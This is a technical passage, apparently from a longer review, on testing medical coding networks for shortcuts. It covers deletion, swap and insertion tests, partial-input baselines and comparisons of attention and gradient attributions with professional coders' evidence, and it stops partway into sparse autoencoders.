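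The table shows several such tests on the invented discharge summary. It assumes a network that recognizes diabetes correctly but infers I10 (high blood pressure) from it. As in the earlier example, the network gives I10 a probability of 75% for patients with diabetes and 31% for the rest. It also infers J44.9 (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) from mentions of the pulmonary clinic. As before, 900 of the 1,000 training notes with J44.9 mention that clinic. Suppose 600 of the other 39,000 do too. The probability of J44.9 is then 60% for notes that mention the clinic and 0.3% for the rest. The network has also learned too little about the word "psittacosis" and gives A70 a probability of only 3.6% when the word appears.

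| Version of the note | E11.9 | I10 | J44.9 | A70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 75% | 60% | 3.6% |
| Blank | 1% | 31% | 0.3% | 0.025% |
| Words in random order | 85% | 75% | 60% | 3.6% |
| Without "type 2 diabetes, controlled by diet" | 1% | 31% | 60% | 3.6% |
| Without "psittacosis" | 97% | 75% | 60% | 0.025% |
| Only "type 2 diabetes, controlled by diet" | 97% | 75% | 0.3% | 0.025% |
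| Only "blood tests confirmed psittacosis" | 1% | 31% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| "Dental clinic" instead of "pulmonary clinic" | 97% | 75% | 0.3% | 3.6% |

Of these four codes, E11.9 and A70 are correct. At a threshold of 50%, the network assigns E11.9, I10 and J44.9.

### Blank and shuffled notes

The weakest test is to give the network an empty note. Any code that still exceeds the threshold is a default answer. In the example, no code does, so the network passes even though it got two of its three codes from shortcuts.

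A blank note can also mislead because it resembles nothing in the training data, so the output may be erratic. It is not neutral either, because a network that relies on mentions of diabetes treats it like the note of a patient without diabetes and gives I10 a probability of 31% instead of the 40% in the no-text baseline. Nobody seems to have published this test for a trained medical coding network.

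Shuffling the words in a note keeps the vocabulary but destroys the grammar. If a code's probability barely changes, the model is relying on individual words to predict it. That is reasonable for a word as specific as "psittacosis", but "psittacosis confirmed, influenza ruled out" and "influenza confirmed, psittacosis ruled out" contain the same words and need different codes. Shuffling shows whether the model uses word order, but not whether it uses the right words.

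### Deleting the evidence

A more specific test deletes one passage and leaves the rest of the note alone. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, call the resulting drop in probability comprehensiveness:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

Here p(x) is the probability of the predicted label given the full text x, r is the passage, and x∖r is the text without it. A large value means the passage influenced the prediction. A negative value means the model became more confident without the passage.

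Deleting "type 2 diabetes, controlled by diet" from the invented note gives a comprehensiveness of 0.96 for E11.9 and 0.44 for I10. The test correctly shows that both predictions depend on the phrase, but someone who knows the coding rules still has to decide that the phrase is evidence only for E11.9.

For rare codes, a difference in probabilities can look negligible even when the effect is large. Deleting "psittacosis" lowers the probability of A70 by less than 0.04, but it divides the odds by about 150. Comparing the scores before the sigmoid function is applied avoids this problem.

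Repetition in a note can make a model seem to ignore evidence that it uses. A note may mention diabetes in the history, the medication list and the discharge diagnoses, so deleting one mention leaves the others. Deleting the passages that professional coders marked doesn't solve this, because the coders who marked evidence in *MDACE* (2023) had learned to look for sufficient evidence, not all of it. They also sometimes marked only part of a phrase, such as "effusions" in "bilateral pleural effusions".

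Deleting text also disrupts the note, so researchers need to compare the result with random deletions. DeYoung and colleagues did this with several classifiers, deleting between 1% and 50% of the words and averaging the drops in predicted probability. On movie reviews, the average drop was 0.058 for random words and 0.129 for the words with the most attention. It was 0.187 for the words ranked highest by LIME, a method that estimates each word's importance by repeatedly altering the text. On a fact-checking dataset, deleting the words with the most attention lowered the probability by 0.037, almost the same as deleting random words (0.034). A small drop may therefore mean that the researchers deleted the wrong words.

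*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) applied the deletion test to CAML, PLM-ICD and LAAT, another network with label-wise attention. Removing the top-ranked words lowered LAAT's performance the most. PLM-ICD's performance fell less, and on the ICD-9 data it also fell less than CAML's. The paper suggests that pretraining helps PLM-ICD extract relevant information from the remaining text. That information could be a second mention of the diagnosis or a condition that usually accompanies it, and the deletion test can't distinguish between the two.

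### Keeping only the evidence

The reverse test discards everything except the passage. The measure that DeYoung and colleagues use for this is sufficiency:

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

A sufficiency value near zero means the passage alone is enough for the prediction, so lower is better. For the diabetes phrase, sufficiency is zero for both E11.9 and I10, so a shortcut can get a perfect result on this measure.

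Keeping only the evidence is more informative about a missed code. The probability of A70 stays at 3.6% when the note is cut to "blood tests confirmed psittacosis", so the rest of the note was not lowering it. A rise to 40% would have meant that something in the removed text counted against A70.

This test misleads when the context changes the meaning of the passage. If a note says "psittacosis ruled out" and the researcher keeps only "psittacosis", the network may assign A70 with high probability, even though it correctly left that code off the full note. A short fragment is also unlike any training note. On the movie reviews, keeping only random words lowered the probability by 0.330, while keeping only the words chosen by LIME lowered it by 0.093.

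PLM-ICD needed relatively little text in the coding study. With only 200 tokens, or 11% to 16% of the input, its performance fell by 10% on the 50 most common codes and by 25% on the full code lists. The study measured how many of the five or eight highest-ranked codes were correct. Common codes dominate those positions, so the metric barely measures performance on rare ones.

### Models trained on part of the text

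Researchers can also train a new model on incomplete inputs. This tests the dataset instead of an existing model, because a high score means the missing part wasn't necessary.

A well-studied medical example is MedNLI, a dataset for clinical inference. For each sentence taken from the medical histories in MIMIC-III notes, physicians wrote three statements about the patient: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. A model has to sort the statements into these three types. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), which introduced the dataset, reports that a classifier scored 61.9% without seeing the sentence from the notes, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

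Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, got 62.6% with a similar classifier and looked for the clues it could be using. They found different habits of writing for each type of statement:

- True statements often replaced a specific term with a general one, such as "antibiotic" for clindamycin.
- Possibly true statements often named common conditions and habits, such as obesity or smoking, that accompany or cause the patient's illness.
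- False statements often claimed good health, with phrases such as "normal heart rhythm". When a statement denied a patient's condition or reported a normal finding, it was of this type 83.8% of the time.

Even the 15 most indicative words for each type appeared in fewer than 0.5% of its statements, so the classifier was probably combining many weak clues. Adding the sentence about the patient to the same simple classifier's input lowered its score to 51%, so a model doesn't necessarily benefit from receiving the whole text.

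The three types are equally common in MedNLI, so label imbalance can't explain these shortcuts. The shortcuts come from how the physicians wrote the statements. Coders assign ICD codes by reading existing notes, so MedNLI's particular clues don't carry over to coding. But the dataset shows that a test with balanced labels can still contain shortcuts.

A high score on partial inputs also doesn't prove that a model trained on complete inputs ignores the rest. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on pairs of everyday English sentences. On their main dataset, a model that saw one sentence of each pair was 70% accurate, and one that saw both was 91% accurate. They then edited 600 examples by hand, keeping the sentence that contained clues to the original answer and rewriting the other so that a different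 answer became correct. The model trained on both sentences was at least 75% accurate on seven of the eight types of change, but only 42% accurate on the eighth, where the answer changed from possibly true to true. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models trained on complete inputs do rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data.

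### Coding from 22% of the note

Douglas, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, shortened MIMIC-IV discharge summaries before training a network to assign ICD codes. They annotated 400 notes and trained one model to find medical terms, such as disorders, procedures and drugs, and another to classify whether each term applied to the patient. They discarded normal findings and anything ruled out or mentioned only hypothetically, then joined the remaining terms in their original order under the section headings. This cut the median note length from 1,627 words to 353.

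They trained PLM-CA, a variant of PLM-ICD, on the full notes and again on the shortened ones.

| Training and test text | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full notes | 59.6% | 26.1% | 28.8 hours |
| Medical terms only | 58.8% | 24.8% | 10.9 hours |

The result shows that 22% of the text contains nearly all the information this kind of network can use to predict the codes. The network can evidently score well without the deleted text, which includes most of the narrative and administrative wording.

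Douglas and colleagues trained a separate network on the shortened notes, so their result doesn't show that the network trained on full notes ignores the 78% that the filter removes. The original network could still rely on a template phrase in the removed text. To test this, they would have to run the original network on the shortened notes without retraining it.

The result also does not show that the new network avoids shortcuts. The shortened notes still contain "type 2 diabetes", so a network can still infer high blood pressure from it. Filtering does not change the code counts either. When Douglas and colleagues examined 200 incorrect predictions, they judged the supporting text insufficient in 17% of cases, often because it named a drug or device associated with the condition instead of the condition itself.

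Experiments with other versions of the shortened notes suggest that rare codes depend more on context than common ones do. Putting the terms and headings in random order lowered micro-F1 by 1.5 points and macro-F1 by 3.0, or about 3% and 12% of the original scores. Keeping the terms that the filter marked as ruled out or hypothetical lowered micro-F1 by only 0.1 points but macro-F1 by 1.2.

Adding drug names to notes that contained only disorders and procedures raised micro-F1 by 1.2 points and lowered macro-F1 by 1.0. This is consistent with the network using drug names as cues for common codes at the expense of rare ones. However, the main comparison used a single training run for each version. If these experiments did too, differences of about a point could be due to chance.

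### Swapping one feature

A swap replaces one feature and leaves the rest of the note intact, so the text remains more natural than after a deletion. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, calculate what a swap should do to a model that has learned the training data perfectly. The model's score is a sum:

score = score from the relevant content + λ(s)

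λ(s) = log [P(s | code) / P(s | no code)]

Here, s is the value of the irrelevant feature, such as the clinic. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the feature is independent of the relevant content both among notes with the code and among notes without it.

In the example, 90% of notes with J44.9 mention the pulmonary clinic, compared with 1.5% of other notes. This makes λ about 4.1 for notes that mention the clinic and −2.3 for notes that don't. Changing "pulmonary clinic" to "dental clinic" therefore lowers the score for J44.9 by 6.4, whatever else the note contains. In the invented note, the probability falls from 60% to 0.3%. In a note that clearly documents the disease and has a score of 9, the probability falls from 99.99% to 93%, and the network still assigns the code. Counting only changes in the assigned codes would miss the effect of the clinic's name in the second note.

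The formula for λ doesn't include the label prior, so an ideal model's sensitivity to a swap depends on how closely the feature is associated with the code, not on how common the code is. Rarity can still matter in practice, because a network may learn a false association from a few notes.

A swap gives misleading results when it changes more than the intended feature or makes the note implausible. A changed prediction can also reflect general fragility rather than a specific shortcut. *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (2021) reports that leading clinical language systems made errors after slight changes to characters or words. Researchers therefore need a control edit that should not change the prediction, such as replacing "dental clinic" with "eye clinic".

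Tests of this kind came to language models from software engineering, where developers check a program's outputs without looking at its internal workings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a tool for writing such tests. In a user study, people with the tool found almost three times as many faults as people without it.

van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, brought the approach to clinical notes. They took three BERT-based models that predict diagnoses or death from MIMIC-III admission notes, and changed the patient's gender, age or ethnicity in 9,829 test notes. The models had nearly the same accuracy on diagnoses, with AUCs from 0.828 to 0.838, but reacted differently. PubMedBERT, the most accurate, was also the most sensitive to gender. It lowered the probability of most diagnoses when the note described the patient as transgender, perhaps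 because the training data contained only seven such patients.

One model gave men a lower probability of urinary tract disorders, which is medically plausible rather than a fault. These models predict future diagnoses from admission notes, so a patient's sex can be legitimate information. It is less legitimate in coding, where the record has to document the diagnosis.

### A gender swap across 16 diseases

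A more recent experiment is closer to coding because it involves identifying diagnoses in discharge summaries. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each patient had a given disease. The prompt contained the note and a sentence stating the patient's gender. They ran each case twice, once with "male" and once with "female", and counted how often the answer changed. They also tested a method for correcting the model's answers.

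| Disease | Answers changed | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| Heart failure | 37.9% | 28.0% |
| Diabetes | 35.1% | 21.5% |
| Venous insufficiency | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Depression | 29.6% | 27.8% |
| High triglycerides | 24.4% | 27.8% |
| Asthma | 14.0% | 13.8% |
| Gout | 9.7% | 7.4% |

Across all 16 diseases, the share of changed answers ranged from 9.7% to 53.5%. The evidence in the notes was the same both times, so at least one answer in each changed pair must be wrong, and the model relied on a feature that should not have affected the diagnosis. The pattern doesn't simply follow real differences between the sexes, since gout is much more common in men but its answers changed least often.

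The experiment doesn't show that label imbalance caused the errors. Sakib and colleagues changed the stated gender, not the number of examples of each disease, and they used a general language model that they hadn't trained on these notes. A high rate for hypertension could also mean that more of those cases were near the model's decision boundary, where a small edit to the text changes the answer.

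Some answers may have changed because of contradictions or the wording of the prompt. The researchers didn't edit the notes, so a note that says "she" could appear alongside a statement that the patient is male. They also didn't measure how often an equally small but neutral change to the prompt would alter the answer. When they reworded the whole prompt, the overall rate of changed answers was 21.2% instead of 25.1%.

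The correction method tracks how the model's preference between "yes" and "no" changes from layer to layer. If an early layer and the last layer favor the same answer and the preference has grown enough, the method pushes the output toward that answer. If both favor "yes" but the preference has not grown enough, it pushes the output toward "no". Otherwise it leaves the output unchanged. This corrected 17.7% of the errors and made 1.3% of the correct answers wrong. It lowered the share of changed answers from 25.1% to 21.5% overall but raised it for two diseases.

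Sakib and colleagues also tried pushing the model's answers toward "yes" or "no" by the same amount on every note. At every strength they tested, this introduced more errors than it corrected. The model's errors therefore don't come from a general preference for "yes" or "no", but the researchers didn't test a separate adjustment for each disease, which would be closer to correcting a frequency shortcut.

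The layer-based method also helped with the drug-use task, where models infer drug use from drinking and smoking. Removing the mentions of alcohol and smoking changed 31.7% of answers before the correction and 16.8% after it. PLM-ICD would need a different version of the method because it doesn't generate words such as "yes" and "no".

### Inserting a suspected word

Insertion is the most demanding test because researchers must predict a specific error in advance. They choose notes with no sign of a condition, add the token they suspect is a shortcut, and check whether the model now assigns the code for that condition.

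For example, researchers could add "Follow-up in oncology" to the invented note. If the probability of a lung cancer code rises from 0.2% to 55%, the phrase alone is enough to produce a false code. Adding "Follow-up in eye clinic" to another copy should leave the probability near 0.2%. If both phrases raise it, the network may be reacting just to the extra text.

The main risk in inserting a phrase is adding real evidence by mistake. "Follow-up in oncology for lung cancer" states a diagnosis, so a network that responds to it is behaving correctly. The test also needs many notes, because a phrase may have no effect in one note and a strong effect in another where the code's score is already close to the threshold.

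### Finding suspicious patterns automatically

Swaps and insertions test only the features that researchers think of. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for features to test. Its main experiment used BERT and RoBERTa, a similar network, trained on MNLI, a general-English dataset with the same three-way task as MedNLI. The procedure has five steps.

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "no" or "never" in the second sentence. This produced 625 patterns.
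2. The system repairs faulty code and merges duplicates, which left 172 patterns.
3. A statistical filter keeps patterns that occur with a label more often than chance would explain. Each pattern has to pass on one part of the data and again on another. The system then selects the ten highest-scoring patterns.
4. The system checks whether the trained network predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. All ten patterns passed.
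5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. Code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The network counts as using the pattern if the associated label's probability drops by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The largest effect came from words shared by the two sentences. Removing this overlap lowered BERT's probability for "true" by an average of 15 points. In a manual check of 100 rewritten examples, 94 kept the correct answer.

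The pattern most strongly associated with a label failed the last step on both networks. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use an association in the data. That is true in general, but this pattern may be a poor example. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing some of the patterns that passed. It appeared in only 1% of the examples with its label, so there may have been too few cases to confirm the effect. Having too few cases would be a much bigger problem for rare codes.

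In movie reviews, the procedure found words such as "worst" and "excellent" that were closely tied to the ratings, but removing them while preserving the opinion barely changed the predictions. In online comments, both networks used all ten selected patterns to detect toxicity. The strongest pattern was insults such as "idiot", which are arguably evidence of toxicity. The last step can show that a network depends on a pattern, but not that the pattern is spurious.

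Ravuru and Srivastava tested the method on inference, toxicity, movie reviews and human preferences between AI answers, not on clinical codes. Applied to coding, the method might flag "psittacosis" as a pattern for A70, the code for that disease, so a coder would have to review the list. The filter makes 516 comparisons for 172 patterns and three labels, but would make about 4.5 million for the same patterns and 26,096 codes. It would need a very strict cutoff to exclude words that appear with a rare code by chance.

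Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that the method can't detect class imbalance. It looks for patterns that a line of code can find in a single text, and how often a medical code is assigned can't be determined from a single text.

### Why the network missed a rare code

Deletion can still help researchers distinguish a frequency shortcut from a shortage of examples if they compare the size of its effect with the training data. In the earlier example, 9 of the 13 notes that contain "psittacosis" carry A70, compared with 1 of the other 39,987 notes. The odds of A70 are therefore about 90,000 times higher when the word is present.

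Deleting the word from the invented note divides the network's odds of A70 by only 150, so the network gives the word far too little weight. Without the word, it gives A70 a probability of 0.025%, which isn't too low, since only 0.0025% of such notes carry the code. The network misses A70 because it hasn't learned how strongly the word indicates it, which points to a shortage of examples.

If the network used a frequency shortcut, deleting the word would divide the odds by the full 90,000, but both probabilities would be too low. The network might give A70 a probability of 5% with the word and 0.00006% without it, when the correct figures are 69% and 0.0025%.

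A single code isn't enough for this comparison, because the figure of 90,000 depends heavily on the one A70 note that lacks the word. If there were two such notes, the figure would be about half as large. Researchers would have to pool hundreds of rare codes and use notes in which the diagnosis appears only once.

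## Comparing the model's evidence with the coder's

An edit tests one change to a note at a time, while attribution methods give every word in the note a score for each code. Researchers can then compare the highest-scoring words with the passages a human coder would cite. If a network assigns I10 (high blood pressure) and its highest-scoring words are "type 2 diabetes", it has probably inferred high blood pressure from the diabetes.

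### Turning a prediction into a ranked list

The simplest way to rank tokens is by attention weight. Label-wise attention already gives each token a weight for each code, so ranking the tokens for I10 only requires sorting their weights. Most explanations of coding networks use these rankings.

The model assigns each attention weight to a position in the note rather than to the word at that position. Before the model calculates attention, its encoder mixes information from the surrounding text into every token's vector. The vector for a full stop can therefore carry information about the diagnosis in the sentence before it.

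Gradient methods go back to the original input. They calculate how much a code's output would change if a token's input vector changed slightly. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, use this score for token n and code j:

gₙ = ‖Xₙ ⊙ ∂fⱼ/∂Xₙ‖₂

Xₙ is the token's input vector and fⱼ is the network's output for the code. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and the double bars give the length of the result. A gradient describes only very small changes, so it can misjudge the effect of removing a word. Like an attention weight, a length has no sign, so a word that counts against a code can score as high as one that supports it.

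Edin and colleagues noticed that the two methods tended to fail on different tokens, so they multiplied each token's attention weight by its gradient score, a method they call AttInGrad. The table uses invented numbers for E11.9 (type 2 diabetes).

| Token | Attention | Gradient score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "diabetes" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| Full stop | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| "hyperlipidemia" | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.012 |

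Attention ranks the full stop first and the gradient ranks "hyperlipidemia" first, but the product puts "diabetes" far ahead of both.

LIME and similar methods, which repeatedly hide parts of the text, are closer to the deletion tests. They are very slow when notes are long and there are thousands of codes. Edin and colleagues needed about 45 minutes per note on a powerful graphics processor.

### Why a convincing list can be wrong

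A list of words is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what the network relied on. Researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing the list with the words people marked as evidence. They measure faithfulness by deleting the listed words (comprehensiveness) or keeping only those words (sufficiency), then measuring how the network's prediction changes.

In the earlier editing example, the network inferred J44.9 (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) from the words "pulmonary clinic". A faithful list of the model's evidence would put those words first, and a coder would rightly find it unconvincing. A list headed by "dry cough" and "pneumonia" would look more sensible but hide the shortcut. Edin and colleagues warn that such a list could persuade coders to accept an incorrect code.

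A poor match with the human coder's evidence may therefore mean either that the network used the wrong words or that the attribution method failed to identify the words it used.

### The evidence that coders marked

The main reference for these comparisons is *MDACE*, for which professional coders reviewed records from MIMIC-III. One team of two coded 302 hospital stays and marked enough evidence to justify each code, which came to 3,934 spans averaging about two tokens each. A second team, which specialized in billing for doctors' services, tried to mark all the evidence in 52 of the same stays and produced 5,563 spans.

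Before the main work, the coders in each team independently annotated the same three charts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.53 in the first team and 0.24 in the second. After they discussed their differences, alpha rose to 0.97 and 0.96. Some of the initial disagreement was superficial, because coders had marked the same diagnosis in different places.

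In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) compared the two teams' work on the documents they had in common. Both teams had assigned the same code in 331 cases, but the second team's evidence included everything the first team had marked in only 55 of them, so even professional coders do not provide a single correct list of evidence words.

The coders also assigned the codes from scratch, although they could consult the original ones. They confirmed only 2,370 of the 5,250 original inpatient codes (45.1%). More than a third of the stays lacked the surgeons' notes, so the coders couldn't verify many procedure codes, which made up 33% of the missing codes. Coding standards may also have changed since the hospital first coded the stays.

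This changes the mix of codes considerably. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, published at the EACL conference in 2026, reports an average overlap per note of 37.0% for all codes and 14.6% for the 50 most common. Of 1,281 codes in the original labels for these stays, 725 do not appear in MDACE. PLM-ICD's eight highest-ranked codes were correct 78.0% of the time when compared with the original labels, and 55.3% of the time when compared with MDACE's labels for the same stays.

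The stays were the same, so the drop of almost 23 points comes from the changed answers. Some of the codes that became errors may be ones PLM-ICD had learned to predict without evidence. Others may be correct codes whose evidence was in a missing document, so the drop doesn't measure how much PLM-ICD relies on shortcuts.

### A second set, with more evidence per code

The EACL paper also introduced RD-IV-10, a set of 150 MIMIC-IV notes with ICD-10 codes. Its annotators received the original codes and looked for text supporting each one, so the mix of codes stayed close to MIMIC-IV's. They marked 5,391 passages, an average of 36 per note, compared with 14 in MDACE. The passages were also longer, averaging 5.4 tokens to MDACE's 2.1.

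One annotator with a medical degree marked all 150 notes, and a second checked some of the codes in 13 of them. Scoring one annotator's tokens against the other's gave an F1 of 53.3%, which fell to 31.6% for whole passages with identical boundaries. These figures provide a rough standard for judging a network's scores.

The annotators found no support for 199 of the 2,422 original code assignments. The code for a history of nicotine dependence, Z87.891, lacked support in 20 notes, more than any other code. The paper attributes this mostly to coding errors, but de-identification may also have removed the relevant text. Either way, a network that predicts the assigned code for these notes must be using something the annotators did not recognize as evidence.

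The marked passages can themselves reflect an association between conditions or treatments. For Z79.01 (long-term use of anticoagulants), they include "aspirin" and "Plavix", which are antiplatelet drugs with their own codes. For atrial fibrillation, they include "Troponinemia", a sign of heart damage. A network that relied on such words would score well on plausibility.

### Training networks to ignore irrelevant words

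Edin and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to depend less on irrelevant words, without being shown the coders' evidence. They used a modified PLM-ICD and three forms of adversarial training, which aims to make a network's predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input:

- A gradient penalty adds λ‖∇ₓL‖₂ to the loss L, which discourages large changes in the loss when the input vectors change slightly.
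- Adversarial noise training searches for small changes to the input vectors that increase the loss most, then trains the network on the altered input as well as the original.
- Token masking hides about 90% of the input and trains the network to give nearly the same output from what is left.

For comparison, they trained one version to match its attention weights to the coders' evidence in 181 notes. They trained every version ten times and tested it on 61 MDACE notes. The table shows the average F1 for matching the tokens in the coders' evidence. A random list scored 0.4%.

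| Training method | Attention | Gradient score | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 31.6% | 41.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 37.7% | 33.0% | 41.2% |
| Token masking | 37.0% | 33.1% | 41.9% |
| Adversarial noise | 35.4% | 31.4% | 39.3% |
| Coders' evidence | 42.2% | 32.0% | 43.0% |

The gradient penalty and token masking improved the gradient lists by about 1.5 points. This effect is small, but larger than variation between training runs would readily explain. For attention, scores had a standard deviation of five or six points across runs, so the differences of about a point are weak evidence. Adversarial noise didn't help with any of the three methods in the table.

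The choice of attribution method mattered more. Replacing attention with AttInGrad raised F1 by 4.9 points in the ordinary network, without changing the network. AttInGrad with token masking scored 41.9%, close to the 42.2% for attention in the network trained on coders' evidence, and did better on both measures of faithfulness.

Training on the coders' evidence raised the attention score by 5.6 points but the gradient score by only 0.4. If the network had started to use better evidence, both scores should have risen noticeably. Edin and colleagues therefore suspect that this training mainly corrected the attention weights as an explanation and changed the network's decisions little.

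The study also does not establish that adversarial training reduced the use of irrelevant words, as Edin and colleagues acknowledge. If the networks had used fewer words, their attribution scores might have become more concentrated, but a measure of concentration hardly changed. Coding performance also barely changed, with macro-F1 at 51.6% after ordinary training and between 51.8% and 52.2% after the three adversarial methods. The networks could therefore have relied on the same shortcuts after either kind of training.

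Many of the failures of attention involved punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits. These make up 32.2% of the tokens in the test notes but only 5.8% of those in the coders' evidence. Attention matched the coders' evidence less well in networks that had more of these tokens among their five highest-ranked. Setting the tokens' attention scores to zero raised F1 from 36.5% to 40.2%.

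Edin and colleagues think the encoder may store information from nearby words in these tokens. The loss doesn't penalize the encoder for where it puts the information, so the location can differ between training runs. That would explain why two networks with similar coding accuracy can produce quite different attention lists.

### Where the matches fail

Beckh and colleagues looked at individual matches in the same 61 notes, using AttInGrad and networks from that study. They chose two of the 50 trained networks for the quality of their explanations, so the results are somewhat better than a typical network's.

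In about 80% of 586 cases, the network trained on coders' evidence selected at least one token that the coders had marked. This is a lenient standard, because one matching token is enough however many others the network selected. Exact matches were much less common.

Two of the researchers then read the cases in which the network's evidence did not overlap with the coders' at all. In 46% of them, the network had chosen equivalent wording from another part of the note. The figure was 53% for a network trained with the gradient penalty instead. Many apparent failures therefore occur because coders marked only one of several mentions.

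Other failures came from how the networks process text. Neither network found the all-caps word "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", which the tokenizer had split into nine pieces. Abbreviations caused less trouble than expected, and the networks recognized both "GERD" and "Gastroesophageal reflux".

Some of the additional words look like shortcuts. The networks selected "ACE", a class of blood pressure drugs, along with "hypertension", and "acyclovir" along with "shingles". They selected "anxiety" as well as "depression" for a depressive disorder. The direct evidence was present in these examples, so the lists don't show whether the drug or the accompanying condition would have been enough by itself. To find out, researchers would have to delete the direct evidence and run the network again.

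The evaluation also leaves out wrongly added codes, the errors that most need an explanation. If a network wrongly assigns I10 to a diabetic patient, the coders have marked no evidence for I10, so there is nothing to compare with the network's evidence. Beckh and colleagues could score only codes that the coders had assigned, including those the network missed. A network could therefore do very well on this test and still wrongly add many codes because of shortcuts. Beckh and colleagues recommend at least reporting the number of wrongly added codes.

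They also found that the evidence for some codes is much more varied than for others. The 133 passages that coders marked for I10 contained only eight different expressions, such as "hypertension" and "HTN", while the 20 passages marked for Z87.891 had 19 different wordings. A network would probably need more examples to learn Z87.891 than I10, even if both codes were equally common.

### Evidence from a language model

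*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* compared three sources of evidence on 64 notes from RD-IV-10. The first was the 200 tokens ranked highest for each code by attention in coding networks. The second was an existing dataset that links medical phrases to standard concepts. The third was the passages that language models picked out as support for a code when given the note and the code.

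| Source | Token F1 | Token F1, ignoring position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 30.1% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Linked phrases | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| LAAT attention | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| PLM-ICD attention | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| CAML attention | 3.1% | 6.5% |

The paper concludes that the evidence from coding networks does not align with human explanations. But PLM-ICD's low score partly results from the fixed list length. The lists contained 173,633 tokens in total, while the annotators marked 12,517. Even if the lists had included every marked token, their F1 could not have exceeded 13.4%. Edin and colleagues instead used a score threshold tuned on annotated notes, which is a major reason their attention lists did much better. The two studies also used different notes and annotation rules.

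The linked phrases also did worse than they should have, because the two datasets sometimes use different codes for the same event. In one note, for example, mentions of "fall" were linked to repeated falls, while the hospital's code was for a fall from slipping or tripping.

Gemini's high score shows that an explanation can be highly plausible without being faithful. Gemini received the correct code and looked for text to support it. The passages it selected may be useful to a coder, but they cannot show why PLM-ICD assigned the code, because Gemini had no access to PLM-ICD's calculations. If PLM-ICD had assigned I10 based on diabetes in a note that also mentioned hypertension, Gemini would probably have selected "hypertension" and made the prediction look well founded.

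The team then used Gemini's passages to train coding networks on the 50 most common codes. When they trained PLM-ICD's attention to match the passages, its token F1 against the human evidence, measured on lists of 50 tokens, rose from 9.5% to 10.6%. Its macro-F1 for codes was almost unchanged, at 67.9% compared with 68.2%.

A different network, trained to label each passage with a code, matched the passages human coders marked better than PLM-ICD trained on the same smaller dataset (26.5% against 4.1% for exact matches). But it was worse at assigning codes, with a macro-F1 of 53.5% against 61.1%. Matching the coders' evidence more closely did not lead to better coding in either experiment.

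### No breakdown by code frequency

None of these studies reports whether how closely the network's words match the coder's depends on how common a code is. The EACL paper gives separate results for only the five most frequent codes in its dataset. Beckh and colleagues group their results by the length of the evidence and the predicted probability. Edin and colleagues separate codes the network found from those it missed.

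A test for frequency shortcuts needs to compare the model's evidence with the coder's separately for common and rare codes. If a network misses many rare codes but ranks the coder's evidence for them highest, it has found the right words but either gives them too little weight or requires too much evidence to assign a rare code. If its highest-ranked words are unrelated to the diagnosis, it probably never learned which words indicate that diagnosis, which suggests it had too few examples.

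Across all codes, Edin and colleagues found that the explanations were substantially worse for codes the network missed than for those it found. If the network usually recognized the evidence and rejected the code only because it was rare, the explanations should have been about equally good. Difficult notes or unusual wording could also have caused the difference, and the overall result may hide a different pattern among rare codes. In the Danish study, for example, the network relied on the right words in many of the suicide-related cases it missed.

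The existing annotations could support results for groups of codes with similar frequencies, but not for each rare code. MDACE's first team assigned 918 different ICD-9 codes a total of 3,414 times, or fewer than four times per code on average. RD-IV-10 has 989 codes and averages about two assignments per code. Researchers would have to group the codes by their counts in the full MIMIC training data and pool the results within each group.

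### Looking inside a token's vector

The tokens ranked highest by attention sometimes include words such as "and", which can't be evidence for any diagnosis. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) examined what PLM-ICD's encoder had stored in the vectors for such words. In their example, "and" was one of the highest-ranked tokens for a postoperative wound infection code.

A token's vector has 768 numbers, but the encoder has to represent many more medical concepts than that. It can do so by using combinations of numbers, so a single number may play a part in several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features from a much longer list, here 6,144:

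f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the original vector, f lists the strength of each feature and x̂ is the reconstructed vector. Wₑ, W_d, bₑ and b_d are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

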